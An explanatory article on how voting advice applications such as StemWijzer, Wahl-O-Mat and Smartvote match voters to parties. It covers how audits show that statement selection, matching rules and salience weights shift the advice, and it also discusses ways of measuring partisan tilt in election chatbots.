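# Measuring partisan tilt in chatbots that answer election questions, and what audits of voting advice applications show

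## How voting advice applications work and what an audit of one tests

A voting advice application (VAA) is a website that compares a voter's answers to a set of political statements with the positions of parties and ranks the parties by agreement. StemWijzer in the Netherlands, Wahl-O-Mat in Germany and Smartvote in Switzerland are among the best known. Civic education agencies, newspapers, broadcasters and universities run VAAs before elections, and most promise neutrality between the parties. *Voting Advice Applications* (Garzia, Marschall and colleagues, 2026) cites a September 2025 census that found VAAs in more than 80 countries, up from 43 in 2016. Over the past two decades, political scientists have tested whether the advice is reliable and unbiased. Voters can now ask chatbots for the same kind of advice, and researchers have begun to test chatbots in similar ways.

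### From the first click to the ranked list

StemWijzer users respond to 30 political proposals by clicking agree, disagree or neither. They can then mark the issues that matter most to them and choose which parties to include, with a minimum of three. The site lists those parties from closest to most distant.

ProDemos, the Dutch foundation for civic education that makes the tool, does most of the work before that first click, starting several months ahead. According to StemWijzer's *Frequently asked questions* for the European elections, its editors draft 60 to 70 statements from manifestos, voter surveys and the news, aiming to balance left-wing and right-wing topics. Researchers call such a set an item bank. The parties answer every draft statement themselves and explain their answers. ProDemos checks the replies against the manifestos and raises any contradictions with the party. The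 editors then cut the list to 30, dropping statements on which too many parties agree, since these do not help voters choose.

A matching rule, the formula that turns a voter's and a party's answers into a score, does the rest. StemWijzer gives a party one point for each statement on which it and the voter gave the same answer. As a percentage:

agreement = 100 × (statements with the same answer) ÷ (all statements)

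Here is the rule at work on an invented voter, two invented parties and five statements.

| Statement | Voter | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abolish tax relief on mortgages | agree | agree | disagree |
| Spend more on defence | agree | disagree | agree |
| Raise child benefit | disagree | disagree | agree |
| Lower the motorway speed limit | neither | agree | neither |
| Build a new nuclear power station | agree | agree | disagree |
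| **Same answers** | | **3 of 5 (60%)** | **2 of 5 (40%)** |

Party A comes first. If the voter marks defence as especially important, StemWijzer doubles the point for that statement, so six points are available and each party has three. This doubling is the simplest kind of salience weight, a number that makes an issue count for more. If the voter also marks the speed limit, Party B leads by four points to three, even though the voter's opinions haven't changed. When the top scores differ by less than 5%, StemWijzer offers a "shootout" of three to five extra statements to separate the parties.

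Other tools also give points for partial agreement. One is Wahl-O-Mat, run by Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb). Under the scoring rule in bpb's *Rechenmodell* (2022), a party earns two points if its answer matches the user's, one if only one of the two answers is neutral, and none if the answers are opposite. The rule doubles the points for statements the user has marked and leaves out any the user skipped. In bpb's example, a user skips two of the 38 statements and marks seven, and the best match among four parties earns 54 of 86 possible points, or 62.8%.

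Smartvote matches voters with individual candidates as well as with party lists. Its standard questions offer yes, rather yes, rather no and no, without a neutral middle, and Smartvote's *Methodenbeschreibung* (2026) codes these answers as 100, 75, 25 and 0. The rule adds up the differences between voter and candidate and divides by the largest possible total. If a voter answers yes four times and a candidate answers no, rather no, rather yes and yes, the differences are 100, 75, 25 and 0. They add up to 200 out of a possible 400, so the site reports 50% agreement, although only one of the four answers is identical. Percentages from Smartvote and StemWijzer therefore measure different things and are not directly comparable.

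### From a booklet to millions of uses

The first StemWijzer was a booklet published in 1989. According to ProDemos' *About the StemWijzer*, it contained 60 quotations from party manifestos and a scoring table that readers used to work out their own result. A floppy disk version followed for the 1991 provincial elections. ProDemos dates the first online version to 1998, but Garzia and Marschall (2012), in *Voting Advice Applications under review*, put it in the mid-1990s. Garzia and colleagues count about 6,500 users of the online version in 1998. Wahl-O-Mat started in 2002 and Smartvote in 2003.

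Usage is now much higher. ProDemos counted 9.1 million uses of StemWijzer before the Dutch parliamentary election of 2023, and its *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026) reports more than 8 million completed questionnaires in 2025, when the country held an early election. bpb's *Wahl-O-Mat zur Bundestagswahl 2025 übertrifft bisherigen Nutzungsrekord deutlich* (2025) reports 26 million uses of Wahl-O-Mat for the German federal election of February 2025, up from 21.3 million in 2021. Smartvote issued over 2.1 million recommendations for the Swiss elections of 2023, according to its *Frequently asked questions*, and reached about one in five voters.

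Surveys give a better idea of how many people use VAAs than usage counts do, since anyone can fill in a questionnaire twice. Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues, in *Do Voting Advice Applications Have Lasting Causal Effects?*, collected representative estimates for 13 countries. More than half of voters used a VAA before recent elections in the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Sweden. The share was about a third in Belgium, Finland and Iceland, a fifth in Germany and Switzerland, and a tenth in Canada and Greece.

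### What the advice does to knowledge and votes

bpb, which makes Wahl-O-Mat, says the tool offers a first orientation and is not a voting recommendation (*Wahl-O-Mat zur Landtagswahl in Sachsen-Anhalt erreicht 1 Million Nutzungen*, 2026). Whether users treat it that way is hard to measure, because people who seek out a VAA differ from people who do not. Recent experiments address this by assigning use at random. Frese, Hix and Lachat (2025), in *Quality Not Quantity*, surveyed 6,501 people in Germany, Italy and France around the 2024 European elections and invited a random half to use a VAA called EuroMPmatch. The invitation had no detectable effect on turnout, on how many people switched party or on scores in a short knowledge quiz some weeks later. They then compared parties that had just reached first place in a user's list with parties that had just missed it, and found that first place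 raised the chance of getting that user's vote by 2 to 6 percentage points.

Germann and colleagues help explain how both results can hold. Before the 2024 British general election, they sent a random half of some 3,350 survey participants through a VAA and recorded the advice each person received or would have received. Users felt closer to the party the VAA ranked first for them, by 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 10 straight after use and by 0.4 points after the election. That party's share of actual votes rose by 6.7 percentage points among voters who had been undecided. Among all voters it rose by 1.6 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. Turnout did not change. When the researchers ignored the advice and only counted switchers, as most earlier experiments had done, the effect vanished. This makes sense because advice can keep some voters with their party and lead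 others to switch, and the two effects cancel out in a count of switchers. The evidence on knowledge is more mixed. Germann and colleagues asked people how close they felt to each party, which is what a VAA displays, while Frese and colleagues quizzed participants on facts about parties and policies. In a Flemish experiment that Garzia and colleagues summarise, young people learned nothing about party positions from a standard VAA but did learn from one written for their age group.

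Effects of this size are small for any one voter, but VAAs have many users. Suppose a VAA has a million users, and a different choice of statements would put another party first for one in ten of them. If the estimate by Frese and colleagues carries over, the party that moves into first place would gain between 2,000 and 6,000 votes. Neither experiment found that VAAs mislead people, and Frese and colleagues found no gain for any political camp from their tool. But the ranking that helps voters find the party closest to them would also influence their votes if it were wrong.

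### What an auditor can vary

Partisan tilt is a systematic advantage or disadvantage that a tool gives a party, relative to a stated baseline, which is the result the auditor counts as showing no tilt. To measure tilt, an auditor usually feeds the tool many voter profiles, which are real or invented sets of answers to political questions. The auditor then calculates each party's advice share, the percentage of profiles for which that party comes first. By changing one part of the tool's design and keeping the rest fixed, the auditor can see how much that part affects the advice shares.

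An audit naturally starts with the choice of statements, because a different selection can produce different advice from the same opinions. Wording needs a separate test with human respondents, because the same person may respond differently to a proposal to "allow" something and a proposal to "stop banning" it. The auditor cannot measure that effect by recalculating the advice from existing answers.

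Party positions can come from the parties, from outside experts or from votes in parliament, and an auditor can check one source against another. Parties and candidates also have a motive to slant their answers, and *The New Mathematics of Democracy*, a 2026 survey of research on voting and representation, lists this among the ways to manipulate a voting advice application (VAA). The matching rule is easier to audit because the auditor can run stored answers through several formulas. *Recommender Systems for Democracy* (2025) concludes that VAAs should not use certain formulas at all. *Hidden Distances* (2026) found that the numerical spacing between answer options can also noticeably change the advice.

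The last step is displaying the results, which may deserve more attention than it gets. Sites show a ranked list, a bar chart, a map or a spider-web diagram, and some include only parties that already hold seats. In an experiment by Germann and colleagues, participants' intention to vote for a party rose only if that party was listed first. So a tie-breaking rule that decides first place could matter more than several points of agreement further down the list.

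A small Dutch audit shows how much an audit's findings depend on its baseline. ProDemos also makes Stemmentracker, a VAA that compares users with how parties voted in the lower house of parliament. Auditors can therefore compare its statements with the complete record the editors drew them from, which most VAAs don't have. Louwerse and van Well (2023), in *Hoe representatief is de stemhulp die terugkijkt?*, calculated how often each pair of parties had voted alike in all non-unanimous votes, then did the same for the votes in Stemmentracker. The broad pattern was the same, but the selection widened the gap between left and right. Two right-wing parties, JA21 and BBB, agreed with left-wing parties about 20 percentage points less often in the tool than in the full record. D66, a governing party, appeared closer to the left-wing opposition in the tool.

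That is tilt when measured against the full record. But Louwerse and van Well point out that a governing party often votes against motions it would support in opposition, so a selection with fewer such motions may reflect D66's views better than the record does. The auditor has to say whether the tool should reproduce the voting record or the underlying views, a choice that no calculation can settle.

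### Four meanings of tilt in a chatbot

A language model generates text one piece at a time, using patterns from the large body of writing its developers trained it on. A chatbot is the product through which people use such a model, and the company that offers it adds its own instructions and often web search. A prompt is the text a user or auditor gives the chatbot to respond to.

A chatbot lacks most of the parts that make a VAA easy to audit. It has no fixed list of statements and no published matching rule, and it can give different answers to the same prompt. "Partisan tilt" in a chatbot can therefore mean at least four things, which the voter and two parties from the table help illustrate.

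One test measures which party the chatbot's own answers resemble. The auditor puts the five statements to the chatbot as if it were a voter, records whether it agrees with each, and applies the matching rule. If it gives the same answers as the voter in the table, it matches Party A at 60%. The test is easy to run because an existing VAA supplies both the statements and the scoring. But on its own, it reveals little about what happens to a voter who never asks for the chatbot's opinion.

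Recommendations bear more directly on votes. To test them, the auditor enters the voter's five answers in the prompt and asks which party fits best. The published rule gives Party A, so a chatbot that names Party B departs from that baseline. If it does so across many profiles, it has a tilt. Some auditors instead use a baseline that expects the tool to recommend each party equally often. That works only if the profiles favour each party equally often; otherwise a tool that followed the rule exactly would fail the test.

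A chatbot can also misstate the parties' positions. If it reports that Party A wants to spend more on defence, the party's own answer in the table shows that this is wrong. Mistakes spread evenly across all parties make the chatbot a poor source of information without tilting it politically. Mistakes create tilt when they mostly affect certain parties, such as small or new ones, or when they consistently shift a party's positions in one direction.

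Framing is the hardest to measure, because a text can favour a party even when every fact in it is correct. A chatbot might introduce Party A through its plans and Party B through its scandals, or include critics' objections to only one of them. VAAs provide no reference answers for framing, so the auditor has to define equal treatment, for example by sending the same prompt about each party, and then have people or another language model score the replies. Even equal treatment is a debatable baseline if one party has had more scandals.

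These properties can vary independently. For example, a chatbot whose own answers lie closest to Party A may still match every voter correctly, and one that declines to recommend any party may misreport Party B's positions. A model's questionnaire score is therefore weak evidence about the advice voters get, unless someone has tested both on the same version of the product.

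## Half a million versions of a Belgian questionnaire

A VAA with 36 statements leaves out most of what parties disagree about, so its builders have to choose what to ask. Walgrave, Nuytemans and Pepermans (2009), in *Voting Aid Applications and the Effect of Statement Selection*, measured how much this choice matters. They took 1,000 people's answers to 50 statements, assembled 500,000 different 36-statement questionnaires, and recorded which party came first for each person on each questionnaire. The people's opinions, the parties' answers and the matching rule stayed the same, so only the choice of statements could change the share of people matched to each party.

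### Drawing 36 statements from 50

The data came from Doe De Stemtest, a VAA that the public broadcaster VRT ran in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, before the general election of June 2007. Political scientists from four universities had drawn up a shortlist of 50 statements. These included proposals to ban smoking in bars and cafés, raise taxes on high pensions, and require companies to hire a certain number of immigrants. Welfare and immigration had more statements than lesser issues such as EU affairs. The builders had balanced the list by issue and direction, tested it on students and collected the parties' answers. In April 2007 a polling firm read all 50 statements by telephone to a random sample of Dutch-speaking adults, who could agree, disagree or stay neutral.

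The published VAA used 36 of the 50. The number of ways to make such a selection is

50! ÷ (36! × 14!) ≈ 938 billion

which is far too many to test, so Walgrave and colleagues drew 500,000 selections at random. For each one, they scored every respondent's agreement with every party, from 0% for disagreement on all 36 statements to 100% for agreement on all of them. They kept only the party at the top of each person's list and worked out the advice shares among the 1,000 respondents. The result is 500,000 advice shares for each party. Their mean is what a typical selection gives the party, and their spread reflects how much depends on the selection. Statisticians call this kind of procedure resampling.

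The researchers acknowledge that counting only the top-ranked party is strict, because users see a whole ranking. But the British experiment by Germann and colleagues gives some support for this choice, since only first place raised people's intention to vote for a party in that experiment.

### How far the advice moved

Three of the five main competitors in Flanders were joint lists of a large party and a small one. All figures in the table are percentages, except the standard deviations, which are in percentage points. "Weighted" refers to a second run with salience weights.

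| Party or joint list | Mean advice share | Standard deviation | Mean, weighted | Standard deviation, weighted | Vote 2004 | Vote 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP.A-Spirit (socialists) | 39.2 | 7.2 | 35.6 | 8.2 | 19.7 | 16.3 |
| CD&V-N-VA (Christian democrats) | 16.0 | 4.1 | 12.9 | 5.1 | 26.1 | 29.6 |
| Vlaams Belang (far right) | 12.5 | 3.6 | 11.1 | 3.7 | 24.2 | 19.0 |
| VLD-Vivant (liberals) | 6.8 | 3.9 | 7.0 | 8.4 | 19.8 | 18.8 |
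| Groen! (greens) | 3.8 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 7.6 | 6.3 |

The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical selection lands from the mean. Most of the unweighted distributions were close to a bell curve, in which about 95% of cases lie within two standard deviations of the mean. For CD&V-N-VA, that means between about 8% and 24% of the advice. Between the least and most favourable selections, the share ranged from 5% to 32% for CD&V-N-VA, from 0.3% to 23% for VLD-Vivant and from 4% to 26% for Vlaams Belang.

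The middle 95% of results is a better guide to what could happen to a party in practice than the extremes, each of which is the most or least favorable result out of half a million. That range is still wide: if 100,000 people use the tool, one selection of statements within it puts CD&V-N-VA first for 8,000 of them and another does so for 24,000. Both selections would consist of statements that experts had vetted and the parties had accepted.

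Doe De Stemtest's selection of 36 was close to the mean for all five, at least when Walgrave and colleagues left out the weights the real site used. The builders had therefore made a fairly typical choice from their shortlist.

The second run used the same 500,000 selections but weighted the statements. Walgrave and colleagues coded the party manifestos by issue and gave each statement a separate weight for each party, based on how much of the party's manifesto dealt with that issue. Agreeing with a party about welfare therefore counted for more if the party wrote a lot about welfare. The average standard deviation rose from 4.3 to 5.5 percentage points. The researchers had expected this, because including or leaving out a heavily weighted statement changes a party's score more.

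The table only partly supports that. About three quarters of the increase comes from VLD-Vivant, whose standard deviation more than doubled. Without it, the average rose from 4.4 to 4.8, and the spread for Groen! shrank. Walgrave and colleagues describe the weighted distributions as normal, meaning bell-shaped, which cannot be right for VLD-Vivant. A bell curve with a mean of 7.0 and a standard deviation of 8.4 would put about a fifth of the selections below zero. Most selections probably gave the party very little, and some gave it a great deal. Manifesto weights can evidently make one party's result very sensitive to the choice of statements. The simulation did not test whether the simpler, user-chosen weights in StemWijzer and Wahl-O-Mat would do the same.

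### Advice shares and vote shares

SP.A-Spirit received 39.2% of the advice on average but 16.3% of the vote in 2007. CD&V-N-VA and VLD-Vivant received a smaller share of the advice than of the vote. All three vote shares lie more than three standard deviations from the mean advice share, so hardly any selection from this shortlist would have reproduced them. Only Groen! had a mean advice share within about one standard deviation of its 2007 vote share.

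Some researchers have treated such gaps as a fault. According to Walgrave and colleagues, Kleinnijenhuis and Krouwel (2007) rated Dutch VAAs by how closely their advice resembled parties' actual strength. But a VAA compares policy positions, while people also vote out of habit, for a leader, or for a party that has a chance of governing. In *Criteria to Evaluate Voting Indicators and a Recipe for a New One*, the economist Loek Groot saw a use for the gap. If a representative sample of voters filled in a sound VAA, a party with a popular leader would probably score lower there than in the election, and the difference would give a first idea of how much support the leader had added.

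The same mismatch appears for individual voters. *Zin en onzin over de Stemwijzer 2002*, by StemWijzer's editors Schuszler, de Graaf and Lucardie, describes a 1994 test in which a polling panel stated how they intended to vote, then answered the tool's statements without knowing their source. The panel saw no advice, so the advice could not have influenced their intentions. StemWijzer would have recommended the intended party to 27% of them. When the editors grouped the parties into four blocs, the figure was 50%, and it rose steeply with interest in politics.

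That last detail is hard to interpret. People who follow politics may choose parties whose policies they share, which would make the tool look accurate for the voters best placed to judge it. Everyone else may have voted for reasons other than policy, or the statements may have missed the policies they cared about. An auditor who uses vote shares as the baseline cannot separate these explanations and will count both as tilt.

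### Why the real spread is probably wider

Any two of the 500,000 questionnaires shared at least 22 statements (36 + 36 − 50), because each used 36 from the same list of 50. On average, two questionnaires shared about 26. Questionnaires from two teams working independently would overlap much less.

Sampling theory gives a rough idea of how much this matters. A voter's agreement with a party is an average over the statements. If the statements come from a limited list without repeats, that average varies less from draw to draw than if the supply were unlimited. The factor is

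√(1 − 36/50) ≈ 0.53

With an unlimited supply of similar statements, agreement scores would therefore vary almost twice as much as in the simulation. Advice shares would very probably vary more too, but not necessarily by the same factor, because they depend on which party comes first rather than on the scores themselves.

Random drawing also has an opposite effect, because it can drop most of the statements on welfare, which a competent editor would notice and correct. The selections an editor would accept from this shortlist are therefore probably more alike than the 500,000 that Walgrave and colleagues drew. Those 500,000 selections could not reflect the variation among shortlists, since they all came from the same one.

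That variety affects the mean as well as the spread. The average of 39.2% for SP.A-Spirit may reflect real sympathy for socialist policies in Flanders, or 50 statements that happened to suit the party. Repeated draws from the same 50 cannot show which explanation is right. Walgrave and colleagues acknowledge that another set of statements might have an entirely different partisan bias.

They nevertheless defend their shortlist. Four political scientists had chosen the statements with care, spread them across issues, avoided wording that favoured left or right, and obtained the parties' agreement. The list met all the usual criteria of VAA builders, so Walgrave and colleagues think another carefully made list would probably produce a similar amount of variation. This is a reasonable defence of the spread, but not of the averages. Balancing issues and wording doesn't guarantee anything about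 which party comes first, and they note that VAA builders do not systematically check how the advice will be distributed among parties when they choose statements.

The simulation also measures each party's share of the advice, which can hide changes in the advice individuals get. If a new selection of statements moves 50 people from the socialists to the greens and 50 others the other way, both parties' shares stay the same although 100 people get different advice. How often two questionnaires recommend the same party to the same person is more relevant to the individual user.

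### One tool in three elections, and two tools in one

Dutch researchers had found signs of instability before the Belgian simulation, and Walgrave and colleagues report two of their studies. In the first, Van Praag (2007) compared each party's share of StemWijzer's advice in the parliamentary elections of 2002, 2003 and 2006. The Christian democratic CDA got 11% in 2002, barely 3% in 2003 and 15% in 2006. The Socialist Party (SP) went from 12% to 8% to 15%. The Labour Party (PvdA) had 17% in 2003 and 10% in 2006, while the SGP, a small Protestant party, had 2% in 2002 and 7% in 2003. Walgrave and colleagues find it hard to believe that Dutch parties and voters changed so much in four years, and consider a change in the statements much more likely.

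They may be right, but the advice shares alone don't establish it, because each election brought a different group of users. The second study, by Kleinnijenhuis and Krouwel, covered people who had answered both StemWijzer and Kieskompas, another Dutch VAA, before the 2006 election. StemWijzer placed the SP first for 28% of their sample, compared with 15% in Van Praag's figures for the same election. The tool was the same, so most of that difference must come from who was answering. The scoring also changed between elections. Until 2002 users could give extra weight to whole themes, and from 2003 to individual statements.

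The distances between parties are better evidence because they don't depend on users. Schuszler and colleagues published the distance between each pair of parties in StemWijzer for 1998, 2002 and 2003. They counted two points for each statement on which two parties took opposite sides and one point if only one of them was neutral, so the maximum for 30 statements is 60. The distance between the CDA and the SP rose from 23 points in 2002 to 39 in 2003, while the distance between the right-wing liberal VVD and the LPF, the party founded by Pim Fortuyn, fell from 20 to 10. Some parties may have changed their views between the two elections, but a 16-point jump in less than a year suggests that the change of questionnaire also affected the distances, as Walgrave and colleagues suspected.

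The comparison of StemWijzer with Kieskompas avoids the problem of changing users, since the same people answered both before the same election. StemWijzer put the CDA first for 13% of them and Kieskompas for 21%. The shares were 28% and 12% for the SP, and 9% and 17% for the ChristenUnie, a Protestant party. Only 43% of the users got the same advice from both tools.

With so many parties to choose from, 43% is still well above what two unrelated rankings would produce by chance, so the tools do measure something in common. But more than half of these users got a different top party depending on which site they used. The statements are not the only possible cause, because VAAs also differ in how they place the parties and calculate the match, and comparing finished products cannot separate these causes. The Belgian simulation isolates the effect of statement selection by keeping everything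 else fixed, though only within a single shortlist.

### Whether the effect has a direction

The 2009 simulation showed that the selection of statements matters, but not which statements help which parties. The paper offers some guesses. A party might gain from statements about issues it "owns", meaning those on which it has a strong reputation and a popular position, or from being the only party on one side of a statement.

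Lefevere and Walgrave (2014), in *A perfect match?*, returned to the Belgian tool to look for a pattern in how the mix of statements affected its matches. They needed a baseline independent of the tool, so they used the proximity model, a classic theory of voting. It places voters and parties on a line from left to right and holds that voters should support the party nearest to them. The researchers could then measure how often the VAA matched people with parties that should be close to them.

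The VAA's advice broadly resembled the model's predictions. When a questionnaire contained more statements that divide left from right, more voters on both the left and the right were matched with parties from their own side. This also favoured parties with more extreme left-right positions. So a builder who improves the match by this standard also gives those parties an advantage.

Simple arithmetic suggests why that could happen. Suppose every statement has a left-wing and a right-wing answer. A radical left party gives the left-wing answer every time and a moderate left party 70% of the time. A voter gives it 60% of the time, which makes the moderate party the closer one on a left-right scale. If the voter's exceptions are unrelated to the moderate party's, the expected agreement is:

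- with the radical party: 0.6 × 1 = 60%
- with the moderate party: 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54%

The radical party comes first because a rule that counts identical answers favors consistent answers. A voter who leans left even slightly will, on average, agree more with the party that always answers from the left, and the same would happen on the right. This is only one possible mechanism, since real voters don't depart from their usual side at random and the actual tool used weights.

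Lefevere and Walgrave also found that parties lose out when a questionnaire has more statements about salient issues. The earlier guess about issue ownership would lead one to expect a gain, although an issue can be salient without any one party owning it. They conclude that builders face tough choices. Dropping left-right statements would help moderate parties but tie the advice less closely to the scale on which many voters place themselves. Avoiding salient issues would make the questionnaire less useful as a guide to the election.

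### Choosing statements to limit tilt

In the early 2000s, StemWijzer's editors calculated the distance between every pair of parties before settling on the final list of 25 to 30 statements, and swapped statements if any pair was fewer than ten points apart. This prevents two parties from becoming indistinguishable, but ten points is a small gap. It can mean that the parties take opposite sides on just five statements, and which of them ranks higher for a voter then depends on those five answers. The check also uses only the parties' answers, so the editors could not use it to estimate how many voters each party would attract.

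Groot examined the 2002 list and found gaps and duplicates. It had four statements on traffic and the environment but only three on the labour market and social security together, and none on privatising public services, which had been an issue in the campaign. GroenLinks, the Dutch green party, stood alone on four of the 30 statements, while the SP and the LPF, at opposite ends of the spectrum, did not stand alone on any. Some pairs of statements divided the parties in nearly the same way. On both voting rights for foreign residents and asylum seekers, for instance, GroenLinks was on one side and almost every other party was on the other. Groot argued that the second statement in such a pair could have been replaced with one on a missing issue.

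Schuszler and colleagues replied that voters need not combine positions the way parties do. A person might want health insurance premiums to depend on income and also want to keep mortgage tax relief, even if hardly any party supports both. That is true, and it makes the second statement informative about the voter, but the statement does little to rank the parties for that person. If the parties divide identically on two statements, a voter who sides with a different camp on each gives both camps the same number of points. The pair affects the ranking only for voters who side with the same camp twice, and for them it has the same effect as giving one statement double weight, although nobody chose to do so.

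In *Detecting biased and redundant statements in voting advice applications*, Gemenis proposes another check, based on how users' and parties' answers are distributed, and applies it to two sets of 30 questions from VAAs for the 2009 and 2014 European elections. A statement is more redundant the less it divides the parties, and more biased the less it divides users. For example, if 90% of users agree with a proposal and only one party opposes it, that party's match score falls relative to all the others for nine users out of ten. If users were evenly split, its relative score would fall for half of them and rise for the other half.

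A builder could use this to remove the most lopsided statements, but doing so would also remove information. If a party really holds an unpopular position on an important issue, voters may want to know, and leaving the statement out protects the party. In a thesis on several parts of VAA design, Bruinsma concludes that the design cannot be neutral, although simple methods can improve it.

Builders can use resampling too. With a pilot survey like the Belgian one, they can calculate the advice shares for a planned selection and see whether these are far from the centre of the results for alternative selections from the same shortlist. This would catch an unusual selection before publication, but not a slanted shortlist, since every alternative would share the slant. To detect that slant, builders would need a second team to write its own list, or a complete set of issues for comparison, such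 as the parliamentary votes that Louwerse and van Well used for Stemmentracker.

Groot suggested replacing the fixed list with a two-stage questionnaire. The first set of statements establishes roughly whether a voter leans left or right. The second, chosen based on those answers, separates the moderate parties from the more extreme ones on that side, so each voter spends more time on statements that distinguish between the remaining likely matches. But voters with different early answers no longer respond to the same questionnaire, and a poorly chosen first set could steer some of them away from their closest party before they see statements on the issues they share with it. An auditor would have to test each route through the questionnaire as well as the statements themselves.

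## The same StemWijzer answers under different matching rules

Walgrave and colleagues kept the matching rule fixed and changed the statements. Louwerse and Rosema (2014), in *The design effects of voting advice applications*, instead took real users' answers to StemWijzer and recalculated the advice under other matching rules. A majority of users would have received different advice if StemWijzer had used another spatial model. How often each party came first also depended strongly on the method.

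A spatial model treats answers as coordinates, so voters and parties are points and the matching rule measures the distance between them. StemWijzer doesn't show users such a space, but its scoring implies one, as Louwerse and Rosema point out in an earlier conference paper, *The Design Effects of Voting Advice Applications*. The simplest model would reduce all the statements to a single left-right score. Others place people on a two-dimensional map or treat every statement as a separate dimension.

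Rosema and Louwerse (2016), in *Response Scales in Voting Advice Applications*, give an example from the earlier study in which more than half of StemWijzer users got a different recommendation when their answers were scored with Kieskompas's calculation method. The answers were the same under both methods, unlike in the 2006 comparison of the two finished tools, so the calculation method alone can change the advice.

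### Distance, direction and weight

Kieskompas uses a five-point scale, which can run from 1 (fully disagree) to 5 (fully agree). Let v be the voter's answer to a statement and p the party's, and let Σ mean "add up over all statements". City-block distance adds up the gaps:

city-block distance = Σ |v − p|

Wahl-O-Mat's points amount to the same rule. Euclidean distance squares each gap before adding and takes the square root of the total:

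Euclidean distance = √ Σ (v − p)²

Suppose a voter is neutral on three statements (3, 3, 3). Party A fully agrees with the first and is neutral on the other two (5, 3, 3). Party B agrees with all three, but not fully (4, 4, 4).

| Rule | Party A | Party B | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| City-block distance | 2 + 0 + 0 = 2 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | A |
| Euclidean distance | √4 = 2 | √3 ≈ 1.73 | B |
| Identical answers (StemWijzer) | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | A |

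Squaring turns Party A's single gap of two points into four, while Party B's three gaps of one point still add up to three. Euclidean distance therefore favours a party that is never far from the voter over one that usually gives the same answer but is sometimes far off. This counts one large disagreement as worse than three small ones, a judgment that should be the voter's but is built into the formula.

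Even with only three answer options, the rules can rank parties differently. Suppose a voter takes a side on five statements. One party gives the same answer as the voter three times and the opposite answer twice, and another gives the same answer twice and is neutral three times. StemWijzer's rule puts the first party ahead by three points to two, while Wahl-O-Mat's puts the second ahead by seven to six.

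All these rules assume that a voter wants the policy at the exact point they chose. Rabinowitz and Macdonald questioned that assumption in 1989 in their directional theory of voting. Rosema and Louwerse illustrate it with a seven-point scale on building a new road. There may be only two possible policies, road or no road, and the point a voter picks may show how strongly they want one of them. A directional rule therefore multiplies the two answers, measured from the midpoint m of the scale, and ranks the party with the highest total first:

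directional score = Σ (v − m) × (p − m)

Mathematicians call this a scalar product. If the statement is that the country should admit fewer asylum seekers, a mildly restrictive voter and a moderate party might both answer 4, while the most restrictive party answers 5. Both distance rules put the moderate party first, because it is 0 away from the voter and the most restrictive party is 1 away. The directional rule gives the moderate party 1 × 1 = 1 and the most restrictive party 1 × 2 = 2, so it matches the voter with the most restrictive party. On a single issue, this happens to every voter on the restrictive side, however mild. With several issues, a strong answer counts twice as much as a mild one, and a neutral answer counts for nothing. The neutral voter in the table would score 0 with both parties.

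EUVox, a VAA for the 2014 European elections, used a hybrid rule that averages city-block distance and the scalar product. *Recommender Systems for Democracy* prints EUVox's scoring table, in which the mildly restrictive voter is still closer to the moderate party, at a distance of 37.5 against 50. But matching strong answers have a distance of zero, while matching mild answers do not, so strong agreement still has an advantage.

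If everyone could only answer yes or no and all statements counted equally, these rules would produce identical rankings, because each score would depend only on the number of agreements. The rankings differ only when somebody is neutral or gives a milder answer.

Salience weights create another difference. The weight w normally multiplies each statement's contribution, as in Σ w × |v − p|. In 2023, Smartvote used Euclidean distance and put the weight inside the square:

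weighted Euclidean distance = √ Σ (w × (v − p))²

Users could choose weights of 0.5, 1 or 2. Because the formula squared the weight along with the gap, a gap on a question with weight 2 added 16 times as much to the total as the same gap on a question with weight 0.5. Under city-block distance it would add four times as much. The weights can also change the order of the parties. If the neutral voter in the table doubles the weight of the first statement, the city-block distances to A and B both become 4, and A loses its lead.

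*Recommender Systems for Democracy* recalculated the advice for Smartvote users who had weighted at least one question. Weights close to 1 helped centre parties, while weights of 0.1 and 10 helped parties on the left and right. A party's share of recommendations changed by up to about 15%. Smartvote lists the weights on an information page but not beside the questions, so many users probably don't know how much a click changes a question's weight. The study proposes a "deal-breaker" option instead, which would exclude candidates who answer differently on that question. This is easier to understand, but a user with several deal-breakers might have no candidates left.

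### Which parties gain in Switzerland

The same study ran the answers of 485,838 Smartvote users from the 2023 Swiss election through seven matching rules. Smartvote recommends candidates, so the study measured each party's share of the top places in users' lists, counting as many places for each user as their canton has seats. These shares show which parties gain from which rule, though they are not quite the same as advice shares. All figures below are percentages.

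| Party | Users who prefer it | Euclidean | City-block | Identical answers | Angular | Smartvote until 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP (social democrats) | 27.6 | 14.8 | 16.7 | 18.8 | 19.4 | 21.8 |
| Greens | 14.3 | 12.3 | 14.2 | 16.5 | 17.3 | 20.1 |
| GLP (green liberals) | 18.3 | 15.1 | 14.2 | 13.0 | 11.9 | 9.9 |
| The Centre | 11.0 | 21.9 | 19.7 | 16.1 | 15.8 | 13.1 |
| FDP (liberals) | 13.5 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 7.8 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
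| SVP (right-wing) | 9.8 | 6.4 | 7.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 9.0 |

The angular rule divides the directional score by the overall strength of each side's answers, so only the pattern of answers matters. Smartvote's old rule was a city-block distance with a bonus when the voter and the candidate gave the same strong answer.

The Centre gets more than a fifth of the top places under Euclidean distance, but only about an eighth under the old Smartvote rule. The SP and the Greens on the left and the SVP on the right all do better under the old rule. The choice of rule therefore shifts recommendations between the centre and both wings, which a test that only looked for left-right tilt could miss.

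Arithmetic on Smartvote's scale of 0, 25, 75 and 100 shows why. Suppose a voter gives only firm answers, and two candidates take the voter's side equally often, one with only firm answers and the other with only mild ones. When they take the voter's side, the firm candidate's answer is 0 points from the voter's and the mild candidate's is 25. When they don't, the gaps are 100 and 75. Under city-block distance, the firm candidate is closer if both side with the voter more than half the time. Under Euclidean distance, they have to do so more than 87.5% of the time, because squaring the gaps gives much more weight to a gap of 100. If the voter gives only mild answers, the mild candidate is closer under both rules.

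Candidates could exploit this by giving milder answers. *Recommender Systems for Democracy* simulated a party whose candidates all did so, for example by changing every "yes" to "rather yes". On average, the party's share of the top places rose by 207% under Euclidean distance and 46% under city-block distance. It fell by 27% under the angular rule and 36% when only identical answers counted. The study recommended replacing Euclidean distance with the city-block or angular rule. Smartvote's 2026 method description now uses city-block distance.

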